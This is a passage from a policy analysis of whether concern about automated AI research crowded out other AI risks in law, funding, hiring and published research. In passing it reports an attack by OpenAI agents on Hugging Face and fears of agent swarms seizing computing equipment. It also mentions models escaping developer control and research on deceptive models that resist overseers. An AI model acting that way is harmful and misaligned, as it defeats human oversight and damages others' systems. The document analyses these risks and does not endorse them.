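- Loss of control, which includes dangers from models that improve themselves or build other models.
- Harmful manipulation, meaning the distortion of beliefs or behaviour among large populations or important decision-makers.

The code therefore treats automated AI research as one source of a wider danger. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, and the examples they must consider include concentration of power, discrimination and environmental harm. Signing is voluntary, but the code helps companies meet binding duties under the EU's AI Act, and the Commission has been able to fine companies for breaching those duties since August 2026.

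California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is narrower. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaping the control of its developer or user, or committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

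The condition about oversight may exclude some misuse. The definition applies if a model attacks a power grid on its own, but it may not apply if a criminal directs the model through each step, because a human supervised the attack. California's legislators thus listed weapons misuse separately but described cyber danger mainly as models acting alone. The definition doesn't cover propaganda, job losses or a bloodless seizure of power.

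SB 53 also covers companies' internal use of their own models, which most AI laws don't. Large developers must explain publicly how they manage catastrophic risks from this use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. They must also send summaries of their assessments of these risks to a state emergency agency, normally every three months. These duties apply to a model that does AI research even if the company never sells it. But the law doesn't limit how much research a company may automate, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, a trivial sum for the largest developers.

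The final version of New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's law but requires companies to report a serious safety incident within 72 hours, rather than California's usual 15 days. The act's main duties begin in January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

Laws on present harms, by contrast, usually forbid a particular use, so nobody has to estimate whether a model could kill 50 people. The EU's ban on AI-generated intimate imagery took effect on 2 December 2026, under amendments described in The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The same amendments postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, until December 2027 and August 2028. China's rules on services that imitate human interaction took effect in July 2026, and the South China Morning Post reported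 that ByteDance and Alibaba planned to disable customised humanlike agents. California's ban on firing decisions made by AI alone is another example.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Risk pathways covered |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Voluntary, with binding duties behind it | Weapons and cyber misuse, persuasion, loss of control; others where a company identifies them |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Weapons misuse, cyberattacks and crimes by unsupervised models, loss of control |
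| New York's RAISE Act | Main duties begin in January 2027 | Much the same as SB 53 |
| EU ban on AI-generated intimate imagery | In effect since 2 December 2026 | Harms already occurring |
| China's rules on human-like services | In force since July 2026 | Harms already occurring |

Legislators had not ignored present harms in favour of catastrophes, although the EU's postponement of rules on high-risk uses of AI shows that protections against ordinary harms can also be weakened. Nothing in the rules themselves suggests that automated AI research was the reason for the delay. Power concentration and gradual disempowerment have the weakest legal coverage. No rule in the table sets a specific duty on either, and only the EU code invites companies to consider power concentration.

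### A letter about one danger

*Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter from employees of the leading AI companies, appeared in July 2026. Its 1,386 signatories include Anthropic's Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They warn that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then improve faster than anyone can understand or control. They ask the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

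The signatories want governments to have a workable way of slowing down later, because no company or country wants to slow down alone. They do not ask for a slowdown now, a point also stressed in The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

The one request that all the signatories made was about automated research. The statement refers only to "emerging risks" that society may need time to address, and doesn't mention biological weapons, cyberattacks, propaganda, surveillance or discrimination. Some signatories raised other dangers individually. Dawn Song, a vice-president at Meta, wrote that AI agents can now find and exploit real software flaws, and Micah Carroll of OpenAI worried about misuse as well as misalignment.

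The letter's vagueness probably helped it gather signatures. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, praised it for being about as explicit as it could be while still attracting so many senior people. He also published a harsher reading by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence. Soares argued that the public would take "emerging risks" to mean recent break-ins by AI agents, while many signatories meant machines that could replace humanity. He wanted a blunter warning about extinction, which would make the letter even narrower.

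The letter is better evidence of what senior researchers agreed on than of what most employees thought. A tally that Mowshowitz reproduced in late July compared signatures with LinkedIn employee counts. About 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. Those who did not sign may have disagreed, not known about the letter, or preferred to keep quiet.

### Amodei's essays

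In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued in September that AI's risks include loss of control, cyberattacks, bioterrorism and serious economic disruption. But he gave two reasons for slowing down now: AI's growing role in building its successors, and the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over much of the internet's computing equipment and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

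He proposed these steps:

1. Every leading company gives outside evaluators ongoing access, much like an employee's, to check its training and safety practices. Anthropic committed to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where competition law would otherwise forbid it.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

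The third step also covers misuse. According to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, Amodei described four levels of possible agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. So he did not treat every risk as a by-product of automated research. But his opening list of risks omits mass persuasion and discrimination, and though it includes job losses, no step in the plan addresses them.

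That last gap is less serious than it looks, because Anthropic had already published a separate framework for dealing with job losses earlier in 2026. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reported that the company said it would back the framework with significant funding. However, rival chief executives publicly supported the pacing campaign, and no comparable alliance formed around the job-loss framework.

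### Critics of the pacing campaign

Dave Karpf's criticism comes closest to the charge of crowding out. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), he accepts that Amodei is sincere but objects to letting the industry decide how it should be regulated. He cites an argument by Lina Khan, a former head of the US Federal Trade Commission, that the agency could do much more to hold AI companies accountable for harm from their products. That would help people AI has already injured and wouldn't require a theory of recursive self-improvement.

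Karpf also doubts that embedded evaluators would stay independent. Amodei compares them to bank supervisors, but governments send those supervisors into banks and can fine a bank that resists. An evaluator at Anthropic would work beside people paid far more for similar skills. Money to match their pay would probably come from people invested in Anthropic's success, and an evaluator who was paid less might soon apply for a job there. Karpf expects the relationship to resemble the one between the energy company Enron and its accountants, who failed to stop a huge fraud.

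He argues persuasively against self-regulation, but he doesn't show that the pacing campaign made regulators do less about faulty products. He would need an example of an agency dropping an investigation, or a consumer bill losing support, after the essay appeared.

Other critics thought Amodei's proposals would not slow AI enough. At the end of November, Amodei (2026) outlined a possible law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, based on risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and controls on the overall pace of AI. The next day, Lifland (2026) replied for the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. He argued that because the US lead over China is much shorter than that, the US should pause AI research and development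 as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international deal. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable.

This dispute is evidence of a narrower debate among people close to the industry. Amodei and Lifland disagree about how much to slow down and whether America can do it alone, but their dispute doesn't cover persuasion or discrimination. It is weaker evidence about Congress or state legislatures, whose members have to respond to many other groups.

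### What the White House signed

The leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September, just over two weeks after Amodei's first essay. Despite its name, the accord reads more like a company safety framework than like the employees' letter. The signatories promised to monitor models for dangers in "cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats" and to keep them from breaking into computer systems without permission, according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

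Each company agreed to four layers of control: technical safeguards, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. None of them limits automated research or the speed of progress, and none covers persuasion, job losses or concentrated power.

The accord has no legal force. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it doesn't appoint a common auditor or set a single method for testing. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised its terms as instructions to press ahead, sound optimistic and "police yourselves". The signatories did write that it may make sense to turn the steps into law as the technology develops.

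| Appeal or agreement | Dangers it names | Absent from its stated dangers | Main request or promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pacing the Frontier* | AI research accelerating beyond human control; unspecified "emerging risks" | Specific kinds of misuse, persuasion, power concentration, present harms | Tools for slowing automated AI development |
| Amodei's September essay | Loss of control, cyberattacks, bioterrorism, economic disruption | Persuasion, discrimination | Evaluators inside companies and coordinated limits on pace |
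| White House accord | Cyber, biological and chemical threats; models hacking without permission | Automated research, persuasion, job losses, power concentration | Internal controls and outside audits |

### Did the appeals change the law?

These laws and government policies came before the employees' letter, so the letter cannot explain which risks they put first. The EU published its code a year before the letter, and the governors of California and New York signed their laws in 2025. Trump's order on voluntary review of frontier models also came before the letter, in June 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that he had cancelled a signing event in May because he did not want to endanger America's lead in AI.

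The appeals may have influenced the accord. Amodei thought its outside auditors resembled the evaluators he had proposed. But he had proposed a permanent team with an employee's access, and the accord promises only assessments of whether a company's controls work. The promise about unauthorised hacking could also be a response to the break-in at Hugging Face rather than to the essay.

Trump rejected the campaign's central idea. When industry leaders backed a slowdown, he called fear of AI a "hoax", according to The New Indian Express. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, China's *Global Times* described Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold back Chinese technology. On the day of the accord, Trump also ordered the US government to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" wherever the law allowed.

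Even a willing legislature would struggle to write a speed limit for AI self-improvement. The New Indian Express compared such a limit with the arms-control treaties that Amodei cites as a model. Satellites can count missiles, but they cannot distinguish a data centre where an AI is training its successor from one where it is answering users' questions. There is also no agreed way to measure the rate of self-improvement, whereas prosecutors can examine an illegal image or count the victims of an attack. This gives legislators a practical reason to keep regulating dangers and harms one by one, whatever they think of an intelligence explosion.

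### Where a trade-off could happen

Laws could most clearly crowd out other AI risks through preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws. The White House has proposed a national framework that would override state AI laws and create no new regulator, according to a machine-written summary in AGORA's database entry *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026). The entry still listed the framework as a proposal in July. Congress could offer rules for the most powerful models in return for ending many state laws on everyday uses of AI.

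Amodei opposes a broad bargain of that kind. Mowshowitz quotes him in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* as arguing that a federal safety law should mainly set a minimum, that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that companies should stay liable for harm caused by their carelessness. Mowshowitz agrees about the most powerful models, but is open to federal law overriding state law on content labels, deepfakes and child safety.

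He is describing a deal he could accept, not one that anyone has made. A strong national rule on deepfakes might protect people better than differing state rules. But if Congress replaced state protections with weaker rules in exchange for a limit on automated research, victims of present harms would lose specific legal protections because of the focus on runaway AI. The bill, its earlier drafts and the votes would show who had agreed to the exchange.

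## What do the funding figures show?

Grants have amounts and dates, so crowding out should be easiest to measure in grant funding. For biosecurity, the published figures are good enough to test whether funding fell. For most other risks from AI, nobody publishes a total, and calculating one requires arbitrary choices.

### How much money there is

The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* is a running digest of the field's donors, published by the grantmaking platform Manifund. The November edition (2026) gives these figures for the largest donors.

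| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45 million |

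Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, supplied about 72% of the 2025 giving in the digest, counting smaller funders, and will probably supply about 54% in 2026. Its priorities therefore matter far more than any other funder's.

Many of these numbers are estimates. An earlier edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* estimated Longview's 2026 giving at about $350 million by doubling six months' growth in a running total on Longview's website. The November edition uses a $200 million target from hiring materials that Longview has since taken down. Macroscopic's $100 million is the most it plans to give across all its fields, including animal welfare. The OpenAI Foundation said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", but it had not published a list of them by November.

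Some money also appears twice in the figures. For example, Coefficient gave $25.6 million over three years to BlueDot Impact, which trains people for AI safety work and makes its own grants. Manifund thinks such overlaps are too small to change the overall picture.

The funders' stated aims are broader than automated AI research. The OpenAI Foundation's resilience programme covers biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI model safety and AI's effects on young people. Macroscopic lists AI misuse, AI welfare and cooperation between AI systems. No funder description in the digest lists automated AI research as a priority, although a funder can care about it without saying so on its website.

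The earlier edition also noted that the big funders, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, had long been in the field. This is evidence against the idea that fear of an intelligence explosion brought in many new donors, who then paid for work on other risks. There may be more new donors now. In September 2026 the German technology investor Jan Beckers committed €50 million, over three to seven years, to a fund that covers cybersecurity, weapons, power concentration and AI's gradual effects on people, as well as loss of control.

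### Did biosecurity lose money?

Coefficient Giving published its own totals in September 2026, in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. "Field-building" in the table means training people and helping new organisations start.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety, security and field-building | $168 million | $351 million | Over $1 billion expected for the year |
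| Biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | Over $150 million by early September |
| Biosecurity's share of the two | 15.2% | 15.6% | Year unfinished |

Biosecurity grants from the field's largest funder rose at least fivefold in under two years, far more than inflation.

Biosecurity's share did not fall in 2025 either. Biosecurity received slightly more than the $62.7 million it would have received if its funding had grown as fast as AI's that year. If AI receives $1 billion in 2026, biosecurity would need about $185 million to keep its 15.6% share. At the pace of the first eight months, it would get about $225 million, which would be enough unless AI funding exceeded roughly $1.2 billion. That is possible, because Coefficient committed $352 million to AI in August alone, as much as in all of 2025.

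The AI row does not mention grants for AI policy, so AI's true share may be larger. The series also starts in 2024, too late to show whether biosecurity's share had already fallen. And even when shares are stable, the amounts can differ greatly. Coefficient's biggest AI safety grant, $160 million for a new alignment research organisation called Resolution, is about as much as it had given to biosecurity in total in 2026 by September.

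If any cause's share of Coefficient Giving's funding fell in 2025, it was probably one other than AI or biosecurity. Coefficient's *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports that total giving rose by over 50%, while giving to AI and to biosecurity each more than doubled. Unless total giving also more than doubled, other causes, such as global health and farm animal welfare, must have grown more slowly. Coefficient said it was also increasing its giving to global health and farm animal welfare in 2026.

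Older data are less reliable. *Historical EA funding data 2025 update* (2025) compiled grants from funders associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. Its author did a quick breakdown of Open Philanthropy's grants and found that funding for AI had risen, while funding for other threats to humanity's long-term future was about the same as in the previous five years. A reader doubted that the other funding had held steady, because several well-known groups that study global catastrophes had shrunk. Both could be right if the money had moved to different recipients. The breakdown also left out other funders, and another reader thought that Open Philanthropy's database might be missing as much as half of its 2025 spending on catastrophic risks.

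### The Survival and Flourishing Fund

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, long financed by the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, is smaller but publishes every recommendation. One analyst looked at the websites of the 89 organisations the fund recommended in 2025 and assigned each one or two cause areas.

The analyst then calculated a range for each cause and took the midpoint as the best guess. The lowest figure counts only organisations that clearly worked mainly or solely on that cause. The highest adds the full grant of every organisation that had the cause as one of its two labels. For example, an organisation that received $400,000 for work on both AI and biosecurity would add nothing to the lowest figure for either cause and $400,000 to the highest figure for each.

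| Cause | Lowest | Highest | Best guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | $28.2 million | $30.6 million | $29.4 million |
| Biosecurity | $2.3 million | $2.9 million | $2.6 million |
| Other global catastrophes | $0.03 million | $0.3 million | $0.2 million |
| Various | $1.3 million | $2.9 million | $2.1 million |

AI received about 86% of the $34.2 million and biosecurity about 7.5%. The gaps between the lowest and highest figures imply that about $2.5 million went to organisations with two labels. That is nearly as much as the estimate for biosecurity, but AI received by far the most money however those organisations are classified.

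The analyst's impression was that the fund used to support a wider range of causes, including nuclear war, general disaster resilience and policy work unrelated to AI or biology. There was no equally careful count for earlier years, so the 2025 figures can't confirm that their share fell. The analyst also noticed that many recipients had switched to AI in the previous year or two, and so classified them by their recent work. A funder could therefore keep supporting the same organisations and still fund fewer causes.

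The 2026 figures are no easier to compare. The fund recommended $63.1 million in its main round and divided the applications into Main, Freedom and Fairness tracks. The Freedom track received $31.2 million, although the fund had expected $2 to 4 million. This doesn't establish that money for preventing power concentration surged, because a track's name doesn't show which dangers its grants address. The fund also announced separate rounds for climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, worth $2 to 4 million each, which is some evidence against a steady narrowing.

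### What the AI total hides

The main problem with all these totals is that they separate AI from other causes, but don't separate automated AI research from other AI risks. If Coefficient had moved $50 million from research on persuasion to research on self-improving AI, the AI row in its table would not have changed.

Funders usually organise calls for proposals by method. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* for technical research, which closed to most applicants in April 2025, offered roughly $40 million for work in 21 areas. These included finding prompts that make a model misbehave, detecting models that pretend to share their developers' goals, and reading a model's internal activity.

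If an area counts towards a risk pathway only when its short description names the danger, one of the 21 areas counts towards biological and cyber misuse. That area is "robust unlearning", which means removing from a model its knowledge of subjects such as virology or software attacks. None counts towards automated AI research, power concentration or persuasion of the public. Many of the others concern models that deceive or resist their overseers, so they count towards loss of control.

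A looser rule gives almost the opposite answer. Open Philanthropy explained its choice of areas with two scenarios. In one, AI becomes able to do most office work and has to stay under human control. In the other, AI systems that match human ability do AI research and improve far beyond that level. If the researcher counts every area that the second scenario helped to justify, all 21 could be attributed to automated AI research, so the same $40 million would support either side of the argument, depending on the rule.

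Other calls present the same difficulty. Open Philanthropy's call on AI governance listed takeoff speeds under one topic, alongside other topics such as law and international agreements. Coefficient Giving's *Capability evaluations are not on track*, which announced a 2025 call for better tests of AI, discusses tests of both hacking and laboratory biology. Hacking tests bear on both cybercrime and loss of control, so the coder would have to guess the purpose even with a complete list of winners.

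A partial list of grants can be misleading, as a 2024 attempt to classify them shows. *Brief analysis of OP technical AI safety funding* found $28 million in Open Philanthropy grants for technical AI safety that year, 68% of it for evaluations and benchmarks. Without evaluations and benchmarks, annual funding seemed to have fallen from $62.1 million in 2022 to a projected $10.8 million in 2024. The author classified most grants by name alone and expected some errors.

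A member of Open Philanthropy's staff replied that the website did not yet show every approved grant, which made 2024 look worse than earlier years. Coefficient Giving's later total for 2024, $168 million, is six times as large as the earlier figure, though the two aren't directly comparable because the later one also covers security and field-building. The emphasis on evaluations came from a single call for tests of AI agents. Coefficient records awarding $25 million through that call before it closed in July 2024, and one call can shape a year's figures without any lasting change in priorities.

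### Sorting a few grants by risk

The next table shows individual grants classified under the strict rule, using only each grant's title or published description. General support for an organisation counts as unclassified unless the description names one danger. The examples come from Open Philanthropy's *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness* page, Manifund, Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* (the fund is industry-backed), and *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). They illustrate the problems and are not a representative sample.

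| Grant | Amount | Strict classification | Why another coder might disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecureBio, Nucleic Acid Observatory | $3.43 million | Biological threats | Early detection also helps against natural pandemics |
| SecureBio, tests of AI agents on tasks that could enable large-scale harm | Not given | Unclassified | The recipient specialises in biosecurity |
| University of Illinois, cyber risks from AI agents | Not given | Cyber | The agents might act for a criminal or on their own |
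| Global Shield, advocacy on global catastrophes | $2.32 million | Unclassified | Open Philanthropy filed it under risks from advanced AI |
| A feature film about gradual disempowerment | $85,000 | Gradual disempowerment | Little room for disagreement |
| Forethought | $200,000 | Unclassified | Its researchers study both intelligence explosions and coups |
| FAR.AI, support from several funders | Over $30 million | Unclassified | Its work on deceptive models fits loss of control |

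The smallest grants are often the easiest to classify, because they pay for one project. FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, by contrast planned to spend its $30 million on technical research, a governance team, fellowships and conferences. Only its internal budget could show how much went to each danger, and even then it would be unclear how to classify a fellowship if the fellow later changed subject. Large grants for general support are also becoming more common. Coefficient says that most of the grants over $20 million it has ever made for catastrophic risks date from 2026.

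Manifund's Trace database covered $3.5 billion of AI safety funding by November 2026. AI assigns most of its cause labels, and Manifund warns that they may be inaccurate. The database also includes Manifund's best guesses for funders that don't report their donations.

Funders could solve much of the problem when they approve a grant, because their staff know why they chose it. They could record the main danger it addresses, any other dangers, and whether the project would still be useful without an intelligence explosion. Researchers could then compare one year with the next without guessing each grant's purpose from its title.

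### Public money

Government grants are also hard to divide by risk. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a dataset that runs to June 2026, lists about $764 million in individual grants but has no category for automated AI research. Its public funders include the UK's AI Security Institute at $159 million, the British research agency ARIA at $74 million, Canada at $36.5 million and the US National Science Foundation at $20 million. The largest category is field-building, at $326 million, partly because it includes the AI Security Institute's own government funding.

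The dataset's author concludes that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023, but this is doubtful because the dataset leaves out donors' annual totals. It contains about $335 million from all sources for 2024 to mid-2026, but Coefficient alone reports $519 million for AI in 2024 and 2025.

The AI Security Institute works on cyber and biological misuse as well as the automation of AI research, so its $159 million can't all be counted as funding for one of them. One of its grant programmes, the Alignment Project, is more clearly for alignment research, but its fund of over £27 million combines public money with contributions from companies and charities, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Schmidt Sciences. Adding the whole fund to the donors' own totals would count some money twice, and researchers can't correct for this because nobody has published how much each donor gave.

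Work on everyday harms is also hard to find in these lists, because most of the funders aim to prevent catastrophes. Project Tailwind, Coefficient's 2026 programme for new organisations, automatically rejects ideas unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI. That rule would exclude most projects on discrimination even if no one at Coefficient worried about automated research. Coefficient does fund some broader work. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) advertises a Coefficient call worth $10 to 30 million on how AI could help or harm health and wellbeing, especially in poorer countries. That is 1 to 3% of what Coefficient expects to commit to AI safety in 2026.

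### Would other risks have received more?

The figures can't show whether the amount or share of funding fell for persuasion, power concentration, gradual disempowerment or cyber misuse. For biosecurity, Coefficient's funding figures for 2024 and 2025 show no fall in either, but the funding might still have grown faster without the focus on automated research.

Coefficient's reasons for expanding give some support to each side. It says its AI work is more urgent because transformative AI, meaning AI that would profoundly change the world, may arrive within a few years. It also wants organisations to be ready for a possible wave of new donations. These beliefs clearly increased the AI budget. But biosecurity expanded at the same time under the same leadership, so the two programmes did not simply compete for a fixed sum.

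Work on different AI risks may still compete for grantmakers' time. Coefficient says that staff time is the main limit on its impact, and that it rejects many proposals, including good ones. A grantmaker who spends a month helping to create an alignment institute can't spend that month looking for someone to study AI propaganda. The effect could be large even if there is money left over. Measuring it would require Coefficient to publish how its grantmakers divide their time and how many good proposals it rejects on each subject.

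BlueDot is one fairly direct example of AI safety money supporting work on another risk. It began in 2022 as an AI safety training organisation and has raised $71 million, including the grant from Coefficient. In November 2026, it listed ten projects that it wanted people to start with its seed grants. All ten were in biosecurity, and AI safety ideas were to follow. Each grant is worth $20,000 to $200,000, but BlueDot has not published how many it has made.

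## What do hiring, training and published research show?

Coefficient Giving has said that staff time limits its work more than money does, so the jobs people choose may matter as much as the grants funders make. Staff lists, training programmes and published papers record some of those job choices, but like the grant data, they rarely have a category for automated AI research.

### What specialists asked for

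The Centre for Effective Altruism runs the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders of work on existential risk. The organisers surveyed attendees in February 2026, before that year's summit, and 59 agreed to make their answers public. The median respondent put the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 at 25%. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that AI capable of automating more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy would exist by 2033.

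The organisers asked whether people working on existential risk should put more or fewer resources into each danger "on the current margin", on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). AI-enabled takeover by humans, such as a permanent authoritarian state, had the highest average, +0.78, and 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more work on it. Work on making a good future better averaged +0.51, and takeover by misaligned AI averaged −0.14. People who expected such AI by 2032 leaned towards more work on misaligned takeover, while those who expected it later leaned clearly towards less.

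Respondents could also choose up to three kinds of work that most needed significantly more resources. They most often chose advocacy, policy and governance, campaigns aimed at companies, and relations between the US and China. Only 15% chose technical AI safety research, which ranked tenth of 14.

These specialists evidently thought that power concentration received too little attention. That is evidence of neglect, but it doesn't show that the focus on automated AI research had drawn people away from the problem. One respondent gave a different reason for moving resources between risks. This respondent expected national security agencies to deal with AI-enabled bioterrorism, and wanted outsiders to concentrate on authoritarian rule because those agencies might help cause it.

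The sample is also a poor guide to the wider field. One critic objected that the organisers chose invitees partly for their shared views, showed them memos in which prominent members of the group urged more work on human takeover, and then polled them. He guessed that the invited group represented about 30% of thinking on existential risk and AI safety. An organiser replied that many attendees had probably answered the poll before reading the memos, and that attendees' votes soon determined which memos were most prominent.

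The critic also objected to the question's wording. Some people may have imagined a growing budget and asked for more of everything, while others may have imagined a fixed budget, where every increase requires a cut elsewhere. The average of −0.14 could therefore reflect how people read the question as much as any wish to shrink work on misaligned AI.

### Where people work

The broadest count of AI safety jobs is Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*. McAleese searched for organisations with Google and an AI research tool, then visited their websites and estimated their staff in full-time equivalents. In 2022 he had estimated about 300 technical and 100 non-technical staff. By September 2025 his estimates had risen to about 600 technical and 500 non-technical.

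The table adds up the technical staff in his list of organisations, leaving out three that had closed.

| Main research area of the employer | Staff in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Miscellaneous technical safety | 190 |
| Interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) | 122 |
| Evaluations | 100 |
| Safety of language models | 82 |
| Safety of reinforcement learning | 29 |
| AI security | 21 |
| All other areas | 60 |

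McAleese's technical categories don't include automated AI research, biological misuse or persuasion. The closest category to power concentration is "lock-in risk research", which has one organisation and two staff. But McAleese gave each organisation a single label, which hides much of the variety in its work. All 40 of Anthropic's staff count as interpretability researchers, although the company also had teams working on misuse, control of AI systems and effects on society.

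The increase in non-technical staff from 100 to 500 is probably exaggerated. If accurate, it would mean that policy and advocacy had grown much faster than technical research. McAleese's own trend line for non-technical work rises by about 30% a year, which implies roughly 230 people in 2022, so much of the apparent increase may come from a more thorough search.

Readers found that the count was too low in some places and too high in others. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a Berkeley group, estimated that it had 18 technical staff, not ten, and noted that many Chinese groups were missing. An employee of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence thought that perhaps a quarter of its 25 listed staff worked on the governance of transformative AI. The non-technical list also includes AI Now and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which do much of their work on present harms.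 So many labels are uncertain that the count can't show which risks gained or lost people, though it can show that the field grew.

### Career advice and training

80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises people on how to do good with their careers, is the clearest example of an organisation that narrowed its aims. For years it compared causes such as global health, animal welfare and pandemic prevention, but in 2025 it made AI its main focus.

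One critic within effective altruism argued that 80,000 Hours was treating the comparison between causes as settled, when a person's skills and motivation might still make another cause the better choice. Another reader had stopped referring people to 80,000 Hours and instead recommended Probably Good, a more general careers organisation. Probably Good had added 148 jobs to its board in four days and labelled ten of them as AI safety. People could still get advice on other causes, but from a different source.

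In 2025, 80,000 Hours shifted its focus from other causes to AI as a whole. Someone who follows its advice might study AI propaganda, secure a company's servers or prepare for an intelligence explosion. To show that the shift hurt work on persuasion or biological misuse, researchers would need to know which AI jobs 80,000 Hours' readers took before and after it.

Forethought made a similar change. Under an earlier name, it supported academic research on how to compare causes and brought dozens of doctoral students from different fields to Oxford. One scholar who works outside AI complained that the new Forethought concentrates on superintelligence and relies mainly on its own employees. Academic research on other causes lost a source of support, but Forethought's research team now includes some of the leading writers on AI-enabled coups, one of the AI risks that critics call neglected.

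Some training programmes are narrower than others. MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars) pairs newcomers with experienced researchers and focuses on machine learning. By one count, it has led more AI safety papers at the major machine-learning conferences than any other organisation. BlueDot's introductory reading covered discrimination, copyright, the treatment of workers and privacy before catastrophic risks. The critic of 80,000 Hours thought this went too far and said that some graduates of the course did not know that existential risk was a concern.

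Attendees at the 2026 summit broadly agreed that AI safety was short of talent, not money. But one member of the effective altruism community called the job market "hypercompetitive" and doubted that one more applicant would add much. Both could be true if there are plenty of beginners but few people able to run an organisation. One survey respondent wanted recruiters to concentrate on experienced people, and described most fellowships as internships for the AI companies. If that is right, training more people will mostly lead to more work on the companies' priorities.

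### Teams at companies and at AISI

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, an annual survey of the field, estimates that safety teams make up less than 5% of the staff at each of five leading companies, and less than 1% at one of them. Safety researchers who study different risks are therefore competing for a small share of each company's jobs, while most other employees build and sell AI.

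Most of the companies had people working on misuse. Google DeepMind had a team that banned abusive accounts and made models harder to trick, and it also had engineers working on automated alignment research. Anthropic had one team for safeguards and another for effects on society. xAI's teams nominally focused on misuse. This information covers only 2025, so it can't show whether anyone had moved from working on one risk to working on another.

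OpenAI's best-known team change does not fit the idea that automated AI research crowded out other work, because the safety project that evidently lost out to other priorities was itself built around automated AI research. The Superalignment team aimed to build a roughly human-level automated researcher that could work on alignment. OpenAI dissolved the team in 2024 after its leaders left, and one of them, Jan Leike, said the company had not given it the computing power it had promised. Arb Research found no named successor in 2025, although one of its reviewers thought related work had continued elsewhere in the company.

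The UK's AISI is a useful comparison because it does not sell AI. McAleese estimated that it had 50 technical and 25 governance staff, and classified all the technical staff as working on evaluations. That category covers a wide range of dangers. AISI has supported tests for weapons of mass destruction and for models that copy themselves, and it has studied the automation of AI research. Its researchers also worked on the 2026 persuasion experiment with professional canvassers. OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its safety framework in 2025.

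### What the field publishes

Arb Research's review covers work published between 30 November 2024 and 30 November 2025. The team collected papers and blog posts from research archives, forums, conferences and social media, and sorted them into research agendas. It spent about two hours on each agenda and, for many of them, estimated the number of people working on it.

| Research agenda | Estimated staff | Outputs listed |
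|---|---|---|
| Attacking models to find weaknesses | 100+ | 57 |
| General tests of ability | 100+ | 34 |
| Tests of autonomy, including AI research | 10 to 50 | 13 |
| Tests for biological and chemical weapons | 10 to 50 | 6 |
| Filters and monitors against misuse | 100+ | 6 |
| Whose values AI should follow | 5 to 15 | 9 |

Work on autonomy tests produced about twice as many outputs as work on tests for biological and chemical weapons. Each area had an estimated 10 to 50 people, so the gap in staff could be large or zero. Few of the autonomy tests were about AI research. Among those that were, RE-Bench compared AI agents with human experts on AI research tasks, and PaperBench asked agents to reproduce published AI research. Other autonomy tests measured agents on long software tasks or had them run a small shop.

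More than 100 people worked on filters and monitors, but the review lists only six outputs. Most of these people probably build protections for products instead of writing papers, so counting papers would make work on misuse look far smaller than it is.

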